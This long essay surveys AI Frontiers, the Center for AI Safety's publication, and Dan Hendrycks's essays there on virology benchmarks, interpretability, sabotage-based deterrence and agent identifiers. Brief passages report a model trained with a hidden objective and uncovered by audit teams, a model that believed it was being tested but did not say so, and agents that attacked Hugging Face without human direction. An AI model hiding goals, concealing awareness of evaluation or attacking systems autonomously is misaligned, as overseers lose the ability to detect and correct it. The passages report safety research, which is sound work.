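# AI Frontiers: the Center for AI Safety's publication on AI policy and risk

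## How AI Frontiers began and how it works

AI Frontiers is an online publication with essays by specialists about AI risks, policy and strategy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched it in April 2025 and funds it. Its editor-in-chief is Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who founded and directs CAIS. On its "About" page, AI Frontiers describes itself as a platform for "expert dialogue and debate on the impacts of artificial intelligence", and many of its authors don't work at CAIS. Hendrycks had published five essays there himself by the autumn of 2026.

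### Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks came to AI policy from technical research. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel proposed the GELU, an activation function (the formula that sets how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input) that developers later built into language models such as BERT and GPT-3. In 2020, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he led the work on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that for several years was the usual test for comparing language models. AI2050, a fellowship programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, made him an early career fellow in 2023. In its profile of him, *Community Perspective*, AI2050 credits him with influential benchmarks for robustness, meaning how well a model handles unusual or hostile inputs. The fellowship supported his work on representation engineering, a way of reading and steering a model through patterns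 of activity across many neurons. The same profile lists him as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI and to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

He founded CAIS in 2022 with Oliver Zhang, who is now executive editor of AI Frontiers. A June 2026 press release, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), gives the organisation's purpose as "reducing societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". Much of its early work was technical. News stories collected on the CAIS site describe a method for reading and controlling the "minds" of AI systems (October 2023) and a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from them (March 2024). CAIS also ran a computing cluster for outside safety researchers who could not afford the chips their experiments needed. It did field-building too, which means recruiting and training new people to work on AI safety. It set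 up an introductory course and, in 2023, a fellowship for academic philosophers. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

CAIS became known to the general public in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, including the heads of the three leading AI companies of the day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ethics Unwrapped describes the signers as executives and engineers in the AI industry, which is too narrow. CAIS's own list also includes the computer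 scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Barto, former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs Angela Kane, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister.

### The launch in April 2025

People who agreed on little else could sign such a short statement because it left out how extinction might come about and what anyone should do to prevent it. AI Frontiers gives authors room to argue about both. In the welcome note of 7 April 2025, the editors of AI Frontiers (2025) wrote that AI affects labour markets, national security and much else, so a useful discussion of it needs people from several fields. They thought those people were not meeting, and described the debate as "fragmented across platforms and siloed within disciplines". The newsletter version of the note is signed by an "Editorial Board", with no individual names.

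The note is mostly a pitch to authors. The editors wrote that an expert who wants to reach the public on AI has to make headway on noisy social media channels or spend years building a following. They offered "a more direct path": the publication would find the readers, including technical researchers, academics and policymakers. An economist with one good argument about automation could then reach people in government without first building a following on X. In *Publish an Article*, the page for prospective contributors, the editors say outright that there is no shortage of expertise or good ideas. Their account of the problem is plausible, but a new publication has no readers yet, so at the start the offer must have rested largely on the audience CAIS already had.

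Within days, CAIS introduced the new publication to that audience in the 15 April issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2025). It recommended six of the first essays and included a passage from each.

The most sweeping of the six, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), argues against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. It starts from the main premise of those who favour a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but draws different conclusions. If the premise is true, China has reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. Losing control of a system stronger than national armies would also be a catastrophe, and a race would leave its makers little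 time to learn how to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would be more powerful than Congress, the courts and the army. Katzke and Futerman call this the Manhattan Trap, after the project that built the atomic bomb.

Their solution relies on a distinction from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In what they call a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each races only if it believes the other is racing. They argue that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, so inspection only has to be good enough for each government to keep some basic confidence in the other. They think this is achievable because a superintelligence project would be detectable from its energy use, its computing clusters and the movements of its researchers. Their argument depends heavily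 on this, since a project small enough to hide would bring the mistrust back. Hendrycks himself had already published a different proposal for managing the same rivalry, in which the threat of sabotage keeps the peace.

In *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a professor at the Hebrew University, wrote about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. He drew on the AI Agent Index, a public database of 67 agents that he, Stephen Casper and colleagues had compiled from public documents and correspondence with developers. Most developers released code and documentation, but fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported safety evaluations by outsiders. Kolt concluded that technical controls, such as identifiers for agents and ways to reverse their actions, have to develop together with existing contract and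 liability law. His figures describe the market of early 2025, when agents still often failed at ordinary errands. Hendrycks took up the idea of agent identifiers in his own essay sixteen months later.

In the Center for AI Safety's account of the other four essays, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow in Texas, argued that governing AI should mean creating opportunity as well as guarding against risk, and pointed to a shortage of computing power that shuts out universities, nonprofits and start-ups. Malcolm Murray, a researcher and "superforecaster" (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), argued that AI companies can borrow much from risk management in finance, cybersecurity and environmental protection, even if nobody can see inside the models. Andy Zou, a co-founder of the security company Grey Swan AI, and Jason Hausenloy, a staff writer at AI Frontiers, explained why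 people can trick AI models into behaving badly. They thought developers could make closed models reasonably secure, but that this might be impossible for models anyone can download. In his own essay, Hausenloy opposed selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits, arguing that such chips help China run AI at scale even if they don't help it build better models.

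Little of this had come in through an open call. Katzke and Futerman had adapted their essay from a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, and a version of Kolt's had already appeared in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Hausenloy was on the staff, and Katzke also wrote for the CAIS newsletter. This is normal for a first issue, because an editor has to fill it before anyone has heard of the publication. The two adapted pieces also fit the stated aim fairly well, since each brought work from a specialist outlet to a mixed readership.

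### Submissions, formats and staff

Anyone with relevant expertise can submit an article through a form on the website. The editors say they choose submissions based on the importance of the ideas and the accessibility of the writing. Neither criterion concerns the author's position. Articles end with an invitation for readers who disagree to pitch their own.

For the second criterion, the editors suggest that an author explain the idea in person to someone from another field, then write it down the way they explained it. The author can also make a ten-minute slideshow, practise presenting it and write from the talk. This is meant to stop specialists from talking past one another and to make authors find out what their main idea is.

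AI Frontiers covers topics including technology and research, policy and regulation, jobs and the economy, and peace and security, according to its newsletter site. It publishes articles on its main website and by email, and a narration service turns them into a podcast. In articles added to the podcast feed in early 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed a market in catastrophe bonds to insure against extreme AI accidents, and Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula looked for gaps in American export controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Poe Zhao compared the business strategies of Chinese and American AI companies, and Benjamin Jones asked how automation might benefit the workers it displaces. These recordings each run for between 12 and 23 minutes.

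AI Frontiers promised new articles every week in its welcome note. Those four episodes span nearly five weeks, from 28 January to 2 March 2026, slightly slower than that pace. In November 2026 the website carried one essay on the 12th, about how biologists could misuse AI, and another on the 19th, about the effective altruism movement's ties to the AI industry.

AI Frontiers has a small team. In 2026, it listed Hendrycks as editor-in-chief, Zhang as executive editor and Adam Khoja as head of publications. The two senior editors, Simon Goldstein and Wesley Holliday, are academic philosophers. Laura Hiscott is a core contributor, and Arunim Agarwal is associate editor. The publication also has a group of advisers who are not on the staff.

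AI Frontiers puts the label "Guest Commentary" even on pieces by its own editors, which can mislead new readers. The label appears above Kolt's article, as one would expect for an outside professor, but also above the editors' welcome note and a September 2026 essay that AI Frontiers lists among Hendrycks's own. Readers have to check an author's biography to find out whether the author is a guest.

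### Hendrycks as editor and author

In Hendrycks's case the biography is plain enough. On his author page, *Dan Hendrycks*, the publication names him as its editor-in-chief and, in the next sentence, as founder and director of CAIS, "which funds this publication". The same two sentences stand at the end of an essay that he co-wrote in August 2026. So the person who has the last word on what AI Frontiers prints also runs the organisation that pays for it, and he writes for it as well. His author page lists five essays:

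- 22 April 2025: *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, with Laura Hiscott, on AI models that outperformed human scientists at solving practical problems in virology.
- 15 May 2025: *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also with Hiscott, against the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the neurons and circuits that produce it.
- 22 September 2025: *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, with Adam Khoja, a reply to critics of the proposal that states deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it.
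- 27 August 2026: *We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents*, with Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Leo Wu, a programme manager at CAIS, on ways to make AI agents traceable to someone answerable for them.
- 9 September 2026: *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), on the danger that its title attributes to utilitarians at AI companies, who hold that one should maximise total wellbeing across all sentient beings.

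Three of the five came out in the publication's first six months. The last two appeared within two weeks of each other, after an eleven-month gap. Hiscott and Khoja are on the staff of AI Frontiers and Wu works for CAIS, so Hadfield is the only named co-author from outside the two organizations.

Hendrycks had been thinking about most of these subjects for some time. In the interview that accompanies his AI2050 profile, apparently given before the first essay came out, he said he was focused on estimating whether AI could help someone make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure. He wanted AI agents to have a duty of reasonable care, much like the one the law places on people. He also worried that if people began to say AI systems deserve rights, "humans wouldn't be running the show".

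## Hendrycks's essays on AI research: virology and interpretability

Hendrycks's first essay for AI Frontiers, in April 2025, was also about the risk that AI could help someone make a bioweapon. He wrote it with Laura Hiscott, and three weeks later they published another, about a branch of AI safety research that they thought had failed. Both essays rely on research results and make strong claims, so readers can compare them with later findings.

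### The virology test

The April essay presented the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark that CAIS had just published with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. The questions are about practical problems in laboratory work, and many are based on problems the experts had run into themselves. The answers are hard to find with a web search. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for harm as well as good.

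Each expert answered questions from their own sub-field that they had not written or reviewed, and the researchers then tested AI models. GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75%, o1 better than 89%, and o3, which OpenAI had released that month, better than 95%.

The raw scores look less impressive. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and the average expert 22.1%. The format partly explains why both scores are so low. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they couldn't ask a colleague or an AI. So the percentiles compare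 a chatbot with a specialist working alone under exam conditions, which isn't how laboratories usually solve problems.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still considered the test a reasonable stand-in for useful skill, and they pointed to other biology benchmarks with similar results. On one test of hazardous theoretical knowledge, o1 scored about 87% against 60% for experts. On two tests of laboratory protocols, the models came within a few points of the expert average. A note in the essay discloses that Hendrycks had advised on two of these three benchmarks. They also wrote that some AI companies had set the threshold for concern in their own safety tests so high that a real virologist, who has the skill to do harm, might fall below it.

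### From wider access to higher risk

Hendrycks and Hiscott break the risk of a biological attack into the number of people able to carry one out, their intent and the severity of the harm. They estimate that there are a few hundred virologists from top programmes, none of whom has wanted to start a pandemic. Their main argument is that if chatbots give the same skills to hundreds of millions of users, the probability of a deliberate release "grows by orders of magnitude".

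The arithmetic works only if a user who can question a model gains the skill the model shows on the test. Hendrycks and Hiscott concede that no freely available model could yet make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise, and most of those hundreds of millions of users have none. The argument is stronger for the much smaller group of people who have some scientific training but lack a specialist's experience, though the essay doesn't estimate how many there are.

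Most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's remedies are meant to add friction, their word for anything that hinders people with bad intentions. AI companies would put filters on their models by default, so that someone with a new account couldn't get detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens. Researchers with a legitimate need could go through vetting to have the filters removed. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers would screen orders for hazardous genetic sequences, and developers would keep AI agents with expert virology skills away from unvetted users. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect friction to give governments time to build up defences such as stockpiles of protective equipment.

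They also wanted companies to build safeguards before any test shows danger, because the work takes months. A developer has to decide which questions a model should refuse, collect examples, train the filters, and then test and refine them across all its products. If it starts only after a worrying result, the public has access to the dangerous capability until the safeguards are ready. The Center for AI Safety reported that xAI, the company Hendrycks advises, added safeguards as a result of the benchmark paper.

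### What novices achieved with AI

In February 2026, two research teams published studies of what untrained people could do with AI. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, called them the most rigorous attempts so far to ground the debate in evidence. The studies' results differ greatly because one tested answers on a computer and the other tested work in a laboratory.

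Zhang and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several AI models, and the others could use only the internet. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it and 22.2% for experts. The researchers report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

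These are large gains, though the VCT result comes from only ten people, who each answered many questions. The advantage also disappeared on a long virology design task where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding the right information. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint that companies had no adequate protection ready.

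The gains nearly disappeared in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that simulated the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 who could use the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off, completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

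So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers then pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing something.

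The trial is the best evidence against the phrase "orders of magnitude", which implies at least a hundredfold increase. Even the top of Hong and colleagues' range is below threefold. If a few per cent of beginners in the control group can finish such a sequence with ordinary web searches, the ability was never confined to a few hundred specialists, and AI adds to a larger group of capable people than the essay assumed. However, the tasks were safe substitutes for the real ones, so the percentages don't apply directly to an attack.

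One of the trial's leaders, writing on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several of them to lower their estimates of current risk. The post also gives reasons for caution. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. The trial also left out trained scientists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial therefore limits how large the effect could have been in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the present.

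METR's policy advice is similar to Hendrycks and Hiscott's. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, also because good filters take months to build. This advice holds even without a huge increase in risk, as long as the danger may grow faster than a company can respond.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott turned from what AI models can do to whether anyone can find out why they do it. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. When the model processes text, its artificial neurons become more or less active. Researchers can record all of this activity but can't interpret most of it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain it by studying single neurons and circuits (sets of connected parts that do one job together). If it worked, a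 company could look for signs of deception inside a model without having to rely on its answers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this is the wrong kind of explanation for AI models, which are complex systems. A huge number of parts influence one another weakly, and the whole has properties that no part has. Scientists usually study such systems as wholes. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following single molecules, and psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice.

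They add an argument about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the rare and unusual cases, which are often the ones in which a system becomes dangerous.

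This argument is convincing against trying to explain a model completely, but weaker against trying to answer smaller questions, such as why a model gave one particular answer or whether it had noticed that someone was testing it. A doctor can find a fracture without a full account of the body. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred method also compresses, reducing a great deal of activity to a few human concepts.

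The rest of their case is a record of disappointments:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, produced pictures of what excites a single neuron in an image model. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.
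- In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning lost it when researchers switched to a different set of sentences.
- A DeepMind team spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components involved in one task, but a slight change in the format of the task made the explanation worse.
- Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a small number of active "features", did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

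They conclude from this that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", that funders and companies should scale the work down, and that safety plans should assume it will fail. They don't ask researchers to stop altogether. The list is mostly fair, but saliency maps concern inputs, so they are a poor example of a search for neurons and circuits. The essay also speculates that mathematically minded researchers are drawn to the field because they like neat theories. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether the methods work.

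### The alternative, and two versions of one sentence

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead of the mechanistic approach. It starts from patterns across many neurons. A researcher can, for example, compare a model's activity when it is honest with its activity when it is not, find the pattern that separates the two, and watch for that pattern or strengthen it. They report that the method has made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. To support working at this level, they mention that a model often keeps most of its behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

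Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend moving resources away from a rival line of research and praise one that Hendrycks helped to develop. Readers can infer his involvement from the sentence "we have used RepE" (the usual abbreviation), but the essay has no note disclosing it, like the one on benchmarks in the virology essay. His involvement is a reason to scrutinize both methods equally, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The essay lists failures only for the rival method. A commenter on the newsletter version raised a possible failure of representation engineering, which assumes that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the model's activity. The commenter suggested that this assumption may not hold in ambiguous situations, where interpretability is most useful.

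The two published versions also open differently. In the newsletter, Google DeepMind "was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability", while on the website its researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders, which the essay calls their leading approach to the subject. The website's wording is the accurate one. DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team continued to exist, and the newsletter's broader wording overstated the strongest piece of recent evidence.

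### Amodei and the interpretability researchers

Hendrycks and Hiscott were partly answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. He wrote that nobody can rule out that a model deceives people, because nobody can catch it planning to. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds a wide range of problems, and expected it within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027.

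Amodei's optimism came from recent results that the essay's list of failures leaves out. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model and had begun to trace how they connect. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei admitted that even a small model might hold a billion concepts, and that his staff had found only a few circuits, by hand.

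He also cited an experiment with a practical purpose, in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden, undesirable objective and four other teams tried to discover it. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders. Another succeeded without them by writing the opening words of the model's reply so that the model revealed the objective in the rest. The team with only ordinary access to the model failed. The tools were not essential, but they were useful, which is hard to reconcile with "roughly nonexistent" returns.

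Researchers in the field were less confident than Amodei. Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long survey of unsolved problems by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda as hopeful that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hope of reverse-engineering models completely. He still thought that a partial view of a model's concepts would help if other methods filled the gaps.

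His team acted on this. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which they could measure progress. They also advised trying the simplest methods first, including steering (pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction) and probing (training a small classifier to read it). Both are standard tools of representation engineering. On this point DeepMind's researchers had moved much closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's position, though they kept their team and its purpose.

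A challenge from the opposite side came in the autumn of 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on single neurons too early. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence, and blames weak tools and design flaws in older models. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main function, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

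*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, followed with evidence that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will fire. If this holds up, it weakens the essay's inference from past failures, since some of those failures came from bad tools. The work is early, though, and testingthewaters (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody knows whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to explain why a model with millions of them behaves as it does, which was the original complex-systems objection.

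### Anthropic's change of focus

Anthropic also announced a change of course on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of models by breaking them into components, but that this had proved difficult. Over the past year it had moved to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models "at different levels of abstraction".

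This is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had predicted, and it comes from the company they criticised most. Their objection to full reverse-engineering has held up well. So has their advice to look at larger patterns, judging by the method now doing best at Anthropic, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the rebuilt pattern matches the original, the words must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the technique helped to reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The technique works on whole patterns of activity and needs no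 list of neurons or circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice to cut resources has fared worse. Lindsey justifies the new focus by citing a growing need for interpretability. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic now runs monitors based on its text-translation tools in production. Safety planners who assumed in May 2025 that the whole field would produce nothing useful would have been wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly answer, though, that these tools owe more to the approach they favored than to the one they attacked.

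Amodei's forecast also looks doubtful. Lindsey said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, less than a month before the start of the year in which Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably.

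## Hendrycks's essays on strategy and values: deterrence, agents and utilitarianism

Hendrycks's other three essays for AI Frontiers discuss how governments, markets and the staff of AI companies might behave. They contain few experimental results, so readers have to judge them mostly on their reasoning.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time. The paper also proposes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and making more chips domestically.

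Like Katzke and Futerman's launch essay, the paper starts from the fear that a state with superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps by disabling their nuclear forces, or lose control of the system. Rival governments would therefore try to disable a superintelligence project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists without any treaty, because AI projects are easy to damage. Their ladder of possible attacks starts with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making chips fail more often. It then moves up to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre wouldn't help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost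 could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

The main trigger would be an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies only made progress ten times faster, they would fit a decade of development into a year. To keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site follows the rules.

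### The critics of MAIM and the replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. China was about six months behind the United States at the time, and they thought it could probably steal an American model. They also thought a country could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to strike back.

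Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become overwhelming once AI systems do the research. At ten times the present speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years. This answers the point about the small lead, but it doesn't address theft or nuclear retaliation. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who defended the paper, counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. That is reasonable, but a stolen model also gives a second country dangerous capabilities, while MAIM is supposed to postpone superintelligence.

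Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that a government would be sure enough of the danger to risk a war by bombing a data centre, since training an AI model is normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake. They add that many American analysts already know these arguments, that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert, and that norms will change as officials understand the stakes. The point about intelligence agencies shows that governments would have the means ready. The rest mostly restates the premise that states will see superintelligence as a mortal threat, which the critics had questioned.

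Their reply to a commentary from the research organisation RAND has the same weakness. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence, which is convincing only to those who already see a bid for superintelligence as a kind of attack.

Both sides cite the American threat to answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that it might deter China from sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite it as proof that a vague threat can work, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the same threat should discourage the attacks that MAIM depends on, and they don't explain why it wouldn't.

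Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state loses its project whether it halts or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. David Abecassis made a similar objection, and his points match those in *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. On this view, sabotage only causes delay. Developers can go back to the last good copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept going. To stop a determined state, a rival would have to threaten more than its AI projects, which would make war more likely.

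Part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply answers this. They want states to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would lose much less by complying than by being attacked. They also say that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so. But for a state that races anyway, they recommend escalation and then unspecified "sober next steps", which comes close to the wider threats that worried MIRI. They don't believe a state would go that far, but if superintelligence determines who survives, as they assume, some governments may take the risk.

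Deterrence also requires a state to know when a rival has crossed a line. A month before the reply, Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the inventors of MAIM admit. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the same difficulty among the first limits of the nuclear analogy. A government could miss a sudden advance, or attack a harmless project because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of striking on suspicion depends on good information more than most policies do.

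MIRI had further doubts about using an intelligence recursion as the redline. AI already helps with AI research and does more of it with each new model, so there may be no single moment when a rival crosses the line. By the time the research is fully automated, there may be little time to react. Abecassis thought a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier redlines if necessary. They also argue that redlines needn't be exact, because law works with vague words such as "reasonable". Their power grid example is less helpful here, since everyone notices a blackout, but people outside a company may not notice that its AI systems have taken over the research.

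Inspections would help, but MIRI found the case for them circular. States are supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary espionage and adding inspections later. This is a possible start, but it would make MAIM least reliable in its first years. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Outsiders can see both activities, but such a rule would stop advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits.

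Wildeford and Delaney's longest objection is that nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable, everyone knows who launched it, and the victim can almost certainly strike back. None of this clearly holds for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer two of these points well. MAIM means disabling a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who did the damage. They compare it to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to respond with, which weakens the comparison. The strategy paper mentions a closer precedent. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

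When he shared the essay, Khoja wrote that it perhaps makes the case for deterrence better than the original paper. It is clearer about what would trigger an attack. Two of the RAND critics have since looked for alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making American AI more resilient, so that the country can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

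### Making AI agents traceable

In August 2026 Hendrycks returned to a subject from the publication's launch, how to govern AI agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) based their essay on a two-day workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies and standards bodies. They worried about harm that nobody can trace. Without a human directing them, agents from OpenAI had recently attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Investigators traced that attack to OpenAI, but if an agent's owner hides, or the agent has no owner, its victims might have nobody to sue.

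Their main proposal is Agent ID, an identifier that would work much like a car's number plate, tying an agent to a person or organisation answerable for it. The owner registers the agent with an independent registry, which issues a code that reveals nothing about the owner. If the agent causes harm, a court can order the registry to identify the owner. A bank or shop could also ask for a profile of the agent, with the model it runs on, the tests it has passed and what its owner allows it to do. Someone selling a cheap product might not ask for anything, while a company renting out AI chips might want to see the whole profile. The registry would also have to track copies, since an agent can split into several versions or merge with others.

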